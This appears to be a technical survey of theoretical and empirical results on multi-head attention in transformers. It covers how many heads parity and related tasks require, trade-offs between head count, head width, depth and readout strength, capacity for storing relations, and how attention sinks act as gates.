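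Some functions, such as parity, depend only on how many of the *n* input bits are 1. Viswanathan and colleagues, and independently Hsu and Xu, found that the number of heads such a function needs equals the number of times its answer changes as the count of 1s rises from 0 to *n*. A majority vote needs one head because its answer changes once, while checking whether exactly two of five bits are 1 needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs *n* heads, the maximum. Viswanathan and colleagues also showed that position information does not reduce the number of heads needed.

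Extra width cannot replace a missing head because each head uses the token vectors in only two comparisons. The head compares them with one query vector to get the scores, and the readout compares them with one direction to get the values that affect the output. So *k* heads use at most 2*k* comparisons. Rajaraman and colleagues used this to show that if *k* heads can compute a yes-or-no function of the bits at any width, they can do it with token vectors of width at most 2*k* + 1.

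Most functions need far more heads than parity does. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that $2^n$ heads are enough for any function of *n* bits, with one head for each subset of the bits to check whether they are all 1. They also proved that for almost all functions, the number of heads needed grows at least in proportion to $2^n/n^2$, because a layer with *k* heads can compute far fewer than the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions unless *k* is enormous. This counting argument gives no example of a function that needs so many heads, and finding a natural one is still an open problem.

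### How the theorems came about

In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number), a linear readout could recover parity only weakly from any single head's output, but almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. This observation prompted the question, and Viswanathan and colleagues see their result for one head as a structural reason for the difference.

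The theorem explains why recovery from one head could not be perfect, but not why it was weak, since an imperfect readout can still do well on a small problem. For example, OR agrees with XOR on three of the four two-bit inputs.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived the main theorems of that paper in about nine and a half hours. The researchers specified the problem and the criteria for an answer, and the model then worked without further help or web access until it finished. It also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a human expert checked that the formal statements matched the claims written in prose.

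In a separate search, the model found a function of ten bits that shows why determining how many heads a function needs is harder than finding a polynomial's degree. The sign of a quadratic polynomial gives the function's answer, so the degree argument shows only that it needs at least two heads, but it actually needs at least three.

### Choosing one of two tokens

A single head can also fail at a task that resembles copying a word from a text. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, defined the endpoint selection problem on a directed graph (a set of points joined by arrows). The input consists of an arrow's starting point, its end point, a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token. The model's output at the query token must give the starting point if the selector is 1 and the end point if it is 2.

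Suppose the graph has one arrow from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *a*. The model must then handle four inputs:

| Arrow | Selector | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to *b* | 1 | *a* |
| *a* to *b* | 2 | *b* |
| *b* to *a* | 1 | *b* |
| *b* to *a* | 2 | *a* |

This is XOR again, with the arrow's direction and the selector as the two bits. In a one-head model, multiplying the lead of *a* over *b* by the softmax's denominator gives the sum of a number that depends on the arrow and a number that depends on the selector. No such sum can be positive for the first and last rows and negative for the other two. Tesfaye and colleagues extended the argument to longer cycles of arrows, so a single head of any width fails on every graph that contains a cycle.

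One head is enough on a graph without cycles, because the points can be ranked so that every arrow leads from a lower rank to a higher one. Tesfaye and colleagues give the starting point slightly more attention weight than the end point, so the model outputs the starting point when the selector is 1. Selector 2 adds a stronger preference for higher ranks, so the model outputs the end point. On a graph with an arrow in each direction between every pair of points, half of the arrows lead from a higher rank to a lower one. The head gets those arrows wrong when the selector is 2, but still gets every arrow right when it is 1. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, which the paper gives as the best possible for one head.

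Two heads solve the problem on any graph, even with token vectors of width 5. In the paper's construction, each head favors one of the two endpoint positions and ignores the selector token if that token names its position. Ignoring the selector leaves more weight for the other tokens. If the selector is 2, the weights are as follows:

| | Weight on starting point | Weight on end point |
|---|---|---|
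| Head 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| Head 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Total | 0.687 | 0.751 |

The end point has the larger total, so the model outputs it. The margin is small, but it is the same whichever points the arrow connects.

Training showed a similar gap. On graphs with arrows in both directions between every pair of nodes, two-head models reached 100% accuracy, while one-head models reached only about 65 to 72%. The one-head models had more than enough width but still fell short of the 75% that a single head can achieve.

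As Hsu and Xu note, the impossibility no longer holds if the answer is read from the output at the selector's position. The query there can depend on the selector, so one head could attend to the starting point when the selector is 1 and to the end point when it is 2. A fixed query token prevents this because its query is the same for either selector. In a transformer with several layers, however, an earlier layer could copy the selector to the query position, which would make the query depend on it.

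### Finding the minimum and the maximum

XOR and endpoint selection each require one answer. Hsu and Xu also studied a task in which one head can easily give either of two answers but has trouble giving both. The input is a list of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *M*. A head can find the minimum by giving smaller numbers much higher scores, so that nearly all its weight goes to the smallest. It can find the maximum by reversing the scores. The difficulty arises when two linear classifiers must read the minimum and the maximum from the same head's output.

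Let *d* be the width of the head's value vectors, *p* the number of binary digits after the point in each entry, and $\ell$ the greatest length of any value vector. Hsu and Xu proved that

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

where the brackets round down. The left side is the width multiplied by a measure of precision, and it roughly counts the bits needed to store one value vector.

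The proof begins with a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, which implies that whatever scores the head gives to the *M* numbers, at least about $\sqrt{M}$ of them have scores that only rise, or only fall, as the numbers get larger. Suppose that the scores rise and that 3 and 8 are among these numbers. A list with one 3 and *n* − 1 copies of 8 has a minimum of 3, so the 3 must outweigh all the 8s in the readout, although each 8 has at least as much attention weight as the 3.

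The value vectors must make up for this disadvantage. In the direction that the readout uses to recognize 3, the value for 8 must be less than 1/(*n* − 1) as large as the value for 3. The same requirement applies between each number in the group and every larger one, so the head needs about $\sqrt{M}$ value vectors that the readout can separate almost completely. A few dimensions can hold that many only if the entries are very precise or very large. If the scores fall instead, the same reasoning applies to the maximum.

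Two heads avoid the conflict because one can favor small numbers and the other large ones. Hsu and Xu give a construction in which each head has values of width 8 ln *M*, rounded up, and every entry is 1 or −1. For a list of 20,001 numbers, the two results compare as follows:

| Largest number *M* | Minimum for one head doing both tasks | Construction, for each of two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 300 |
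| 100,000 | 317 | about 400 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | about 680 |

At 100 million, two heads have a large advantage. A single head with values of width 64, as in the original transformer, would need about 156 bits of precision per entry. At 10,000, the bound shows no gap because it requires fewer bits than either of the two heads uses. It also shows no gap at 100,000, a realistic size for a language model's vocabulary. One head may need more bits than the bound requires at these sizes, but the theorem does not prove that. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, and Hsu and Xu do not know whether a nonlinear readout could avoid the bound.

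### What a stronger readout can recover

In a real transformer, a feed-forward layer follows the attention layer, and it can do much more than compare a weighted sum with a threshold. For the head that favors 1s, the outputs on 00, the mixed inputs and 11 are 0, 0.75 and 1. If *y* is the output, a small feed-forward layer can compute

$$y - 4\max(0,\; y - 0.75)$$

which gives 0, 0.75 and 0. One head followed by this layer therefore computes XOR, as Viswanathan acknowledged in the original post. Tesfaye and colleagues found something similar for endpoint selection. In their experiments, one head with a small feed-forward network did about as well as two heads without one, using a similar total number of parameters.

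The strength of the readout and the number of heads can replace each other to some extent. If the readout is a polynomial of degree *D* in the output coordinates, Hsu and Xu proved that *H* heads can compute the XOR of *n* bits only if

$$D \times H \ge n$$

Together, *H* heads produce a ratio of polynomials of degree *H*, and a readout of degree *D* raises this to at most *DH*. By a classical result, a polynomial whose sign gives the parity of *n* bits must have a degree of at least *n*, so *DH* must be at least *n*. Hsu and Xu also showed that every combination of *H* and *D* that meets this condition works. For 12 bits, a linear readout needs 12 heads, a cubic readout needs four, and a readout of degree 12 needs one.

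A similar trade-off applies when a feed-forward network replaces the polynomial. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) approximates such networks by ratios of polynomials. With *h* heads and a network of width *m* and constant depth $\ell$, the product $h\,m^{\ell}$ must grow almost in proportion to the number of bits. This assumes that the gap between the network's outputs for odd and even inputs does not shrink too quickly as the input gets longer. One head is enough if the network can grow with the input.

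However, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of every length, even with a feed-forward network. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity on *n* bits, this number is *n*. For a fixed one-layer transformer, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of log *n*. One head can compute a majority vote, whose average sensitivity is about $\sqrt{n}$ because a single bit matters only when the vote is almost tied.

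Allowing some errors does not help much with long inputs. Hsu showed that if the number of heads and the degree of the readout stay fixed, a layer's agreement with parity gets closer to chance as the input grows. But parity is unusually demanding because changing any single input bit changes the answer. Few questions about a text are that sensitive to every word, so failing at parity is weak evidence of how a one-head layer would do on ordinary language.

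More layers remove the limit. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite earlier constructions that compute parity with two layers, the minimum according to their own theorem. Those constructions relied on unusual features, such as position information that depends on the length of the input. The paper's own construction uses four layers but works with ordinary softmax attention and the mask that language models use. Its size stays fixed as the input grows, whereas a single layer computing parity must eventually grow, however many heads it starts with. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether some explicit function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a moderate number in a network with a few layers.

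The theorems about parity also allow the model to get wider as it gains heads, whereas designers of real models usually divide a fixed width among the heads.

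## Are many small heads better than a few large ones?

A model of width 512 can have one head of width 512 in each layer, eight heads of width 64, or 32 heads of width 16, all for about the same amount of computation. Vaswani and colleagues compared five such splits in their English-to-German translation model. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

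| Heads | Width of each head | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 |

One head did worst, and 32 heads did worse than 8 or 16. The models rank in the same order by perplexity. But the differences are small and each setting has only one reported score, so some of the differences may be noise.

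In another test, "Attention Is All You Need" kept eight heads and narrowed only the queries and keys. BLEU fell from 25.8 to 25.4 at a key width of 32, and to 25.1 at 16. Models with the same key widths but more heads scored higher, at 25.8 and 25.4 respectively. The total key width across all heads therefore seems to matter, as well as the key width of each head.

### What a narrow head cannot do

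Bhojanapalli and colleagues attributed the drop in performance at high head counts to a limit on the attention patterns a narrow head can form. A head's scores form a table with one row for each query and one column for each key. Each score is a dot product of two vectors of width $d_k$, so the rank of the table is at most $d_k$, just as the width of the output layer limits the rank of a language model's logits.

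A head can provably produce any pattern of positive weights if it is at least as wide as the sequence is long and no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The query and key matrices can then set each score separately to the logarithm of the desired weight. For some inputs, a narrower head cannot produce certain patterns, whatever its matrices.

They compared this theorem with results from BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. For most of its training it read 128 tokens at a time, so with eight heads each head is exactly as wide as the sequence is long. The team trained versions with more heads and tested them on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI):

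| Heads | Width of each head | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

The scores start to fall where the theorem's limit begins, but only slightly. On MNLI, the models differ by at most 0.6 points, and each model's reported variation is 0.2 to 0.4 points.

As a remedy, Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the width of each head at 128 and chose the number of heads freely. In a model of width 512, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95, about the level of BERT-large, which is twice as wide. But the model also grew from 168 million to 319 million parameters. Two of their other models allow a fairer comparison because each has 218 million parameters. The one with 16 heads of width 128 scored 90.43 on SQuAD, and the one with 8 heads of width 256 scored 90.33. Both scored 83.9 on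 MNLI, so at these widths it made little difference whether the model had more heads or wider ones.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the theorem's limit explains only part of the effect of head width. With eight heads, widening each head from 64 to 128 should remove the limit for sequences of 128 tokens, yet it raised the SQuAD score by only 0.09 points. Widening them further to 256 raised it by 0.73, perhaps because of the extra parameters. In a smaller language model that read up to 256 tokens at a time, adding heads of width 32 kept improving the predictions, even though that width is far below 256.

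*Hydra Attention* (2022) describes an image classifier of width 768 whose accuracy dropped sharply with more than 12 softmax heads, when each head was narrower than 64. A version that used linear attention, without softmax, kept roughly the same accuracy as the number of heads rose to 768, each of width one. Heads that narrow can form only very simple patterns, so a restricted set of patterns is probably not the only reason the softmax version lost accuracy.

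Today's language models are far from meeting the theorem's condition. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) notes that most transformers have heads of width 64 to 128, even though model width has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA. Designers have mostly used the extra width to add heads. None of these heads can produce every attention pattern on an input of thousands of tokens, though they rarely need to.

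### How many relations can a layer store?

The weights of a head in a trained model have to store which tokens it should attend to when they appear. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studied how much key width this takes. The task starts from a fixed list of relations between items, such as from each country to its capital. The layer then receives some of the items and must find every related pair among them. If France and Paris both appear, the layer must attend from France to Paris. The same weights have to work for every selection of items.

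Adler measures the cost by the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the width of each head's keys. For *m* items, *m′* relations and a model of width *d*, the layer needs at least

$$D_K \;\ge\; c\,\frac{m'}{d}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where *c* is a constant. The simplest proof counts bits. There are about $2^{147{,}000}$ ways to choose 10,000 relations among 10,000 items, so the weights need at least 147,000 bits to distinguish them. In a model of width 512, each unit of key dimension comes with 1,024 weights, half of them for the query and half for the key. If each weight reliably holds two bits, the total key dimension must be at least 72. This bound is the same for one head of width 72 as for nine of width 8, so it does not favor either design.

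Several heads have an advantage because of how Adler builds a layer that stores the relations. Suppose first that every item has its own coordinate in the residual stream, so no two items' vectors overlap. Each target gets a random signature of, say, 64 entries, each 1 or −1. The target uses this signature as its key, and the item that should attend to it uses the same signature as its query. The dot product of a matching pair is 64, while two unrelated signatures typically have a dot product around 8 in size, so a threshold of 32 separates them. One head is enough in this case, and its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items.

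A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors must overlap. When a head looks up the signature for France, it also picks up faint copies of the signatures for other items. The same happens when it computes the key for Paris. Adler shows that if a head stores relations for *B* items, the resulting noise in its scores is about

$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

while the score of a matching pair is about $d_k$. Keeping the noise below the signal requires

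$$d_k \;\ge\; c\,\frac{B^2}{d^2}\,\log m$$

The width a head needs grows with the square of the number of items it serves. If *h* heads divide the items equally, each needs $1/h^2$ of the width a single head would need, so together they need $1/h$ of it. The saving stops when each head serves about *d* items, because every head needs a width of at least about log *m* to keep its signatures apart. The best number of heads in this construction is therefore about *m*/*d*, which reduces the total key dimension from about $(m/d)^2 \log m$ for a single head to about $(m/d)\log m$.

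This explanation for having several heads differs from the one Vaswani and colleagues gave in 2017. In Adler's main case, every item has exactly one target, so a head never has to attend to two positions at once. Several heads help because a head can't mix an item's signature into its scores if it doesn't store that signature.

Adler derived these formulas for a simplified layer that counts a relation as found if its score in any head exceeds the threshold. This rule matters because adding up the scores from all heads instead would make them equivalent to one wide head. A version with softmax gives a similar result but needs wider heads. As with any softmax, the gap between the top score and the rest must grow with the logarithm of the number of competing positions. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the gap in Adler's construction is proportional to $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the width must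 grow with the square of that logarithm. With softmax, the advantage over a single head shrinks from a factor of *m*/*d* to about *m*/*d* divided by log *m*.

The single-head requirement applies only to heads built from signatures in this way. Adler writes that it "is not a lower bound for all conceivable single-head designs", so another single-head design might do better. Experiments can at least show whether training produces one.

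In the first experiments, Adler trained simplified layers to store one relation for each of 64 to 512 items, in models 16 to 64 wide. Accuracy rose from poor to nearly perfect over a narrow range of total key dimension. The smallest total that worked closely followed the formula, at about 1.19 times *m* log *m* / *d*, and each head was then only 5 to 24 wide. A single head often failed at every size tested, while several heads succeeded at much smaller totals. The advantage of several heads remained when Adler added softmax or values, but it nearly vanished with 64 items in a model of width 32, where the vectors overlap less.

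The most realistic test used a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token vectors, which Adler froze so that training could not rearrange them. The layer had to memorize a successor for each of 6,144 common tokens. Each prompt contained 16 pairs of tokens and a query token, and the correct answer was the token paired with the query's successor. The two tokens in each pair shared a position, so a head needed to attend to only one position.

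With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly as the total key dimension went from 64 to 512, and the best models were nearly perfect. Four or eight heads usually did best, which fits the theory, since 6,144 tokens divided by a width of 768 is eight. With one head and a total of 256 or more, some training runs collapsed to an accuracy near zero and the rest stalled at about 0.81. A wider head can express everything a narrower one can, so the collapse must be a training failure. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap also comes from training failure and how much comes from interference.

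### Why the two results are compatible

Bhojanapalli and colleagues considered every pattern over a sequence, including those that spread different weights over all the positions. Adler's heads need only put most of their weight on one position for each query, which takes far less width. Amsel and colleagues cite a result that a width of about log *n* is enough for any sparse pattern over *n* positions, and the width Adler's simplified heads need also grows only logarithmically.

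Both accounts also imply that heads can become too narrow. In the GPT-2 test, eight heads did worse than fewer heads when the total key dimension was 64, which gave each head a width of 8. The best split depends on the total width and the patterns the heads have to form, so an intermediate number of heads can do best, as in the 2017 comparison.

But a narrow head is not always sufficient, even when it only needs to attend to a single position. Adler's items come from a fixed list, so the weights can hold a short signature for each one. Amsel and colleagues studied a task with no such list, where the layer receives several unit vectors and must return the one closest to the query vector. The vectors can point in any direction, so every coordinate can matter.

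One head as wide as the vectors solves this task easily. It uses each vector as its own key and value, and multiplies all the scores by a large number so that the closest vector gets nearly all the weight. This works for any number of vectors. A narrow head compares vectors along only a few directions. Adding up the scores of several narrow heads before the softmax would recover the full comparison, but each head applies its own softmax first, and the layer adds up only the results.

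Amsel and colleagues proved that the number of narrow heads needed grows at least as a power of *d*/*r*, where *d* is the width of the vectors and *r* is the width of each head. The power rises as the permitted error falls, and for very small errors the number of heads needed grows exponentially with *d*. This holds even when there are only two vectors to choose from.

In their experiments with standard multilayer transformers, models with full-width heads learned the task easily, while models with narrow heads struggled. Even two heads of half the width did much worse than one full-width head. The researchers proved that with a second, nonlinear layer, a moderate number of narrow heads can be enough for short inputs, but they conjecture that long inputs require full-width heads. A few large heads are better for this task, but its data are perfectly symmetric, unlike a language model's tokens,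 which come from a fixed vocabulary.

### When there are too few heads

Widening a head does not help if the layer has to combine separate information from several positions. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which every position holds a vector and a list of *q* positions. The correct output at each position is a function of the *q* vectors at the listed positions.

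They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task efficiently with *q* heads, and that for some such functions it needs roughly *q* heads however wide they are and however much training data it has. In their example, the output depends on the sum of the squared lengths of the *q* vectors. With vectors of *d* entries and *H* heads, the average squared error is at least

$$1 - \frac{(q+d)\,H}{q\,d}$$

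For ten vectors with 1,000 entries each, the bound is about 0.9 with one head and 0.5 with five, and it reaches zero only at about ten heads. One head is not enough because it returns an average of the vectors, and the average does not determine their lengths. One head could be enough if the task were only to return the average of the *q* vectors.

The proof allows any feed-forward network after the attention layer, unlike the theorems about XOR and parity, which assume a linear readout. But it also fixes how the vectors enter the layer. If each position's vector had its own block of coordinates, a single head with equal weights would preserve the whole sequence. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this design and calls it impractical, because the width has to grow with the length of the input. For 1,000 positions with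 64 numbers each, the head would have to be 64,000 wide, and the feed-forward network would have to do all the remaining computation.

Yu and colleagues studied how large that network must be when the heads have ordinary width. In their tasks, the answer depends on *D* features of the sequence, each the minimum of some function over many of the positions. Adding a list's maximum to its minimum is an example with *D* = 2, since reversing the numbers' signs turns their maximum into a minimum. With *D* heads, each head can find one feature. The number of parameters needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is then at most proportional to a power of $1/\epsilon$, and the exponent does not depend on the length of the input.

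With *s* heads, fewer than *D*, a one-layer transformer with bounded weights needs a number of parameters that grows at least in proportion to $(1/\epsilon)^k$, where

$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)\,s + 1} - 1$$

Here *T* is the length of the input and *n* is the width of each head. The proof uses two sequences that give almost the same attention output but require clearly different answers. A feed-forward network with bounded weights must be very large to turn such similar outputs into different answers.

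The exponent *k* grows in proportion to the length of the input, so the resources needed grow exponentially with length, but wider heads reduce the exponent considerably. For the sum of the maximum and the minimum of 1,000 numbers, one head of width 2 has an exponent of 61, while one of width 64 has an exponent of about 2.8. At 100,000 numbers, even the wider head has an exponent of about 378. Having too few heads therefore matters most when the input is much longer than the total width of the heads.

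Yu and colleagues tested the threshold on a task with four features, using one-layer transformers with one to five heads and sequences of 8 to 128 vectors. With fewer than four heads, the error was larger for longer sequences. With four heads, the error nearly disappeared at every length. Each added head also made the layer wider in these models, but the trend was similar when they kept the total width at about 32. So on this task, having enough heads reduced the error even though each head was narrower.

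A similar change appeared on real data. In one experiment, two-layer transformers received a search query and 8 to 64 passages from the MS MARCO collection, and had to pick the passage that answered the query. With fewer than about 12 heads per layer, accuracy fell as the number of passages rose, but with more heads it stayed stable. In four-layer models that classified images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the change came at about 10 heads. The team measured accuracy on the training data to separate what a model can express from how well it generalizes. Each new head also added 32 units of width in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so the improvement may not come from the number of heads alone.

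The thresholds of 12 and 10 also come from models of a particular depth. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the number of layers times the number of heads per layer has to reach *D*, and a test of two-layer models on artificial data supported this. If they are right, a deeper model would need fewer heads in each layer.

The need for several heads can also vary within one model. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed heads step by step from a trained translation model. The layers that link the translation to the source sentence failed badly after losing more than 60% of their heads. The layers that attend within one sentence still supported reasonable translations with only 20% of theirs, according to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*

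### Can depth replace heads?

A head can use the results of heads in earlier layers, but not those of other heads in its own layer. In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) tested whether this makes stacking heads better than placing them side by side. They rearranged BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, into a model with 384 layers of one head. They also divided each feed-forward layer into 16 narrower ones, so that both models had 384 heads and about 336 million parameters, and needed nearly the same amount of computation.

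| | 24 layers, 16 heads each | 384 layers, 1 head each |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 84.3 | 85.7 |

The deep model also did better on seven of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests, with an average gain of about one point. Using one head per layer and eight times the usual depth raised a translation model's score from 27.9 to 28.4 BLEU. The gains may not come from attention alone, because the deeper models also have many more feed-forward layers.

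This result suggests that a model can do without several heads in each layer if it has enough small heads in sequence, at least when the model can be made deeper. It is not evidence in favor of one large head, because all the heads in the comparison are 64 dimensions wide, including those that have a layer to themselves.

The deep models were much harder to train. Both the 384-layer model and the deep translation model failed to train with ordinary starting weights, but trained successfully with Admin, a method of choosing starting weights to keep very deep transformers stable. A 144-layer version of the smaller BERT-base model could learn with either kind of starting weights, and it beat the ordinary version by a similar margin both times, so Admin does not explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of placing several heads in each layer is more stable training.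 They also found that it saves time, since training computation for the deep translation model ran about half as fast as for the ordinary one.

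## Which limits of softmax remain however many heads there are?

Each head has its own softmax, whether the heads run side by side or in sequence, so two limits apply to every head. Its weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and they disperse when the input is long enough.

The fixed sum matters because many heads are useful only occasionally and should otherwise add nothing to the residual stream. But a head can't give every position a weight of zero, and an average of ordinary value vectors would add irrelevant material. Trained models usually avoid this with an attention sink, where the head gives nearly all its weight to one position, often the first, whose value vector is close to zero. The weights still sum to one, but the head adds almost nothing.

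### How a sink switches a head off

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

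A strong sink can switch a head off only if its value is small. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the longest value vector has length $V$. The other positions then contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so if the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound. If a sink gets 99% of the weight and the output is at most 1% as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most about 2% as long as the longest one.

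Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this explanation by adding an extra key to each head of small language models, with its value fixed at zero, as another place to put the weight. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. With the extra key, none did, and 73% of heads gave that much to the extra key. The validation loss barely changed (3.72 against 3.73). When they made the fixed value large instead of zero, the sinks moved back to the first token.

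More heads do not prevent attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that changing the multi-head design made no difference to whether sinks appeared. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

However, some sinks do not switch a head off. In DINOv2, a family of image models, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks with very small value vectors and others with value vectors of ordinary length. Setting the small ones to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but setting the ordinary ones to zero changed it substantially. Sinks of the second kind send much the same vector to every position, while those of the first send almost nothing, and the attention pattern alone is not enough to tell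 them apart.

### A proof that softmax can require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax head to form an attention sink. In one such task, every sequence begins with the same start token, and one later token is marked as the trigger. All tokens after the first contain random numbers. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

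At position 1, the head can attend only to the start token, so that token gets all the weight. Since the output there must be zero, the start token's value must be close to zero. If position 2 is not the trigger, the output there is essentially the second token's value times its weight, so one of the two must be close to zero. But the same token can also appear just before a trigger, where its numbers must be included in the average. The head computes values with the same matrix in both cases, so it cannot erase those numbers at position 2. Instead, it has to shift the weight from the second token to the start token.

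Ran-Milo extends this argument to every later position. As the model's worst error approaches zero, the start token's weight approaches one at all positions except the trigger. For a stack of layers with one head each, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink for at least one position.

In the experiments, which used 16-token sequences, a trained softmax head gave the start token nearly all its weight at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test sequences. Ran-Milo then replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions. The weight on the start token fell to almost nothing, and accuracy was comparable. The same contrast appeared in a model with two layers of two heads each and in one with four layers of four heads each, although at least one softmax head in the larger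 model had no sink.

The theorems cover only one head per layer. With two heads, a sink is no longer strictly necessary, because the outputs can cancel. Suppose both heads average all the tokens after the first, but the second head's output matrix is the negative of the first's, so together they add zero. At the trigger, the second head attends to the start token instead, which leaves the first head's average. Neither head needs a sink at the ordinary positions, but this solution uses two heads for one job, and their attention patterns have to match closely on every input. Ran-Milo's model with two layers of two heads did not learn this solution in training, and every head had a strong sink.

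The task is also stricter than language modeling. It requires an output of zero and is scored by the worst error at any position, whereas a real model can tolerate small contributions from an idle head. The proof explains why heads like the one for apostrophes have sinks, but it doesn't show how many heads in a language model need one.

### Are sinks useful?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing its positions too much. Over many attention layers, mixing can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart, and a head that puts its weight on a sink mixes almost no information between positions.

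To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they removed the start token. But removing the token may do other damage too. In small models that they trained with this token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their training experiments avoid this problem. The models all had about 120 million parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, but with different context lengths. Models that saw only 128 tokens at a time had essentially no sinks, while those with longer contexts had many, as one would expect if longer inputs cause more mixing. All the models reached a similar validation loss.

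The evidence on model size is less consistent. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter one. Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.3 and found that sinks became more common with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

The argument about mixing is compatible with the idea that a sink switches a head off, since a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. It supports the need for some way to limit mixing, but not necessarily a sink. Models with another way to switch heads off can predict text at least as well without most of their sinks.

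### Changing the attention function instead

The main alternatives to plain softmax differ in which of the two limits they remove. The table's last column assumes that scores stay within a fixed range as the input grows.

| Change | What it does | Can a head add nothing without a sink? | Can one position keep a large share of the weight in very long inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heads | Adds more softmax patterns | Only if heads cancel | No |
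| Sink term | Adds a learned number to the softmax denominator | Yes | No |
| Output gate | Multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid attention | Sets each weight separately | Yes | No, because the other weights add up |
| Score scaling | Multiplies scores by the logarithm of the input length | No | Yes, if its score is far enough ahead |
| Subtraction | Subtracts one softmax pattern from another | Only if the patterns cancel | No |

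### A sink term is a gate

A sink term puts the escape route into the formula itself. With $Z = \sum_l e^{s_l}$ for the ordinary softmax denominator and a learned number *b*, the new weights are

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^{b}} = a_j\,\sigma(\ln Z - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The last step holds because dividing the top and bottom of $Z/(Z+e^b)$ by $Z$ gives $1/(1+e^{\,b-\ln Z})$. The factor $\sigma(\ln Z - b)$ is the same for every position, so it multiplies the head's whole output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* includes this proof that a sink term is equivalent to a sigmoid gate.

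For example, let $e^b$ be 10. If four positions have scores whose exponentials are 1, 7, 1 and 1, then $Z$ is 10 and the head's output is half its usual size. If no position matches and all four scores are −3, $Z$ is about 0.2 and the output falls to about 2% of its usual size.

An ordinary sink works in almost the same way. If the first position's value is zero, the head's output is the softmax average over the other positions, multiplied by a gate that uses the first position's score instead of *b*. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this implicit gating. So a plain softmax head can learn a gate, but only by using up a position and its value.

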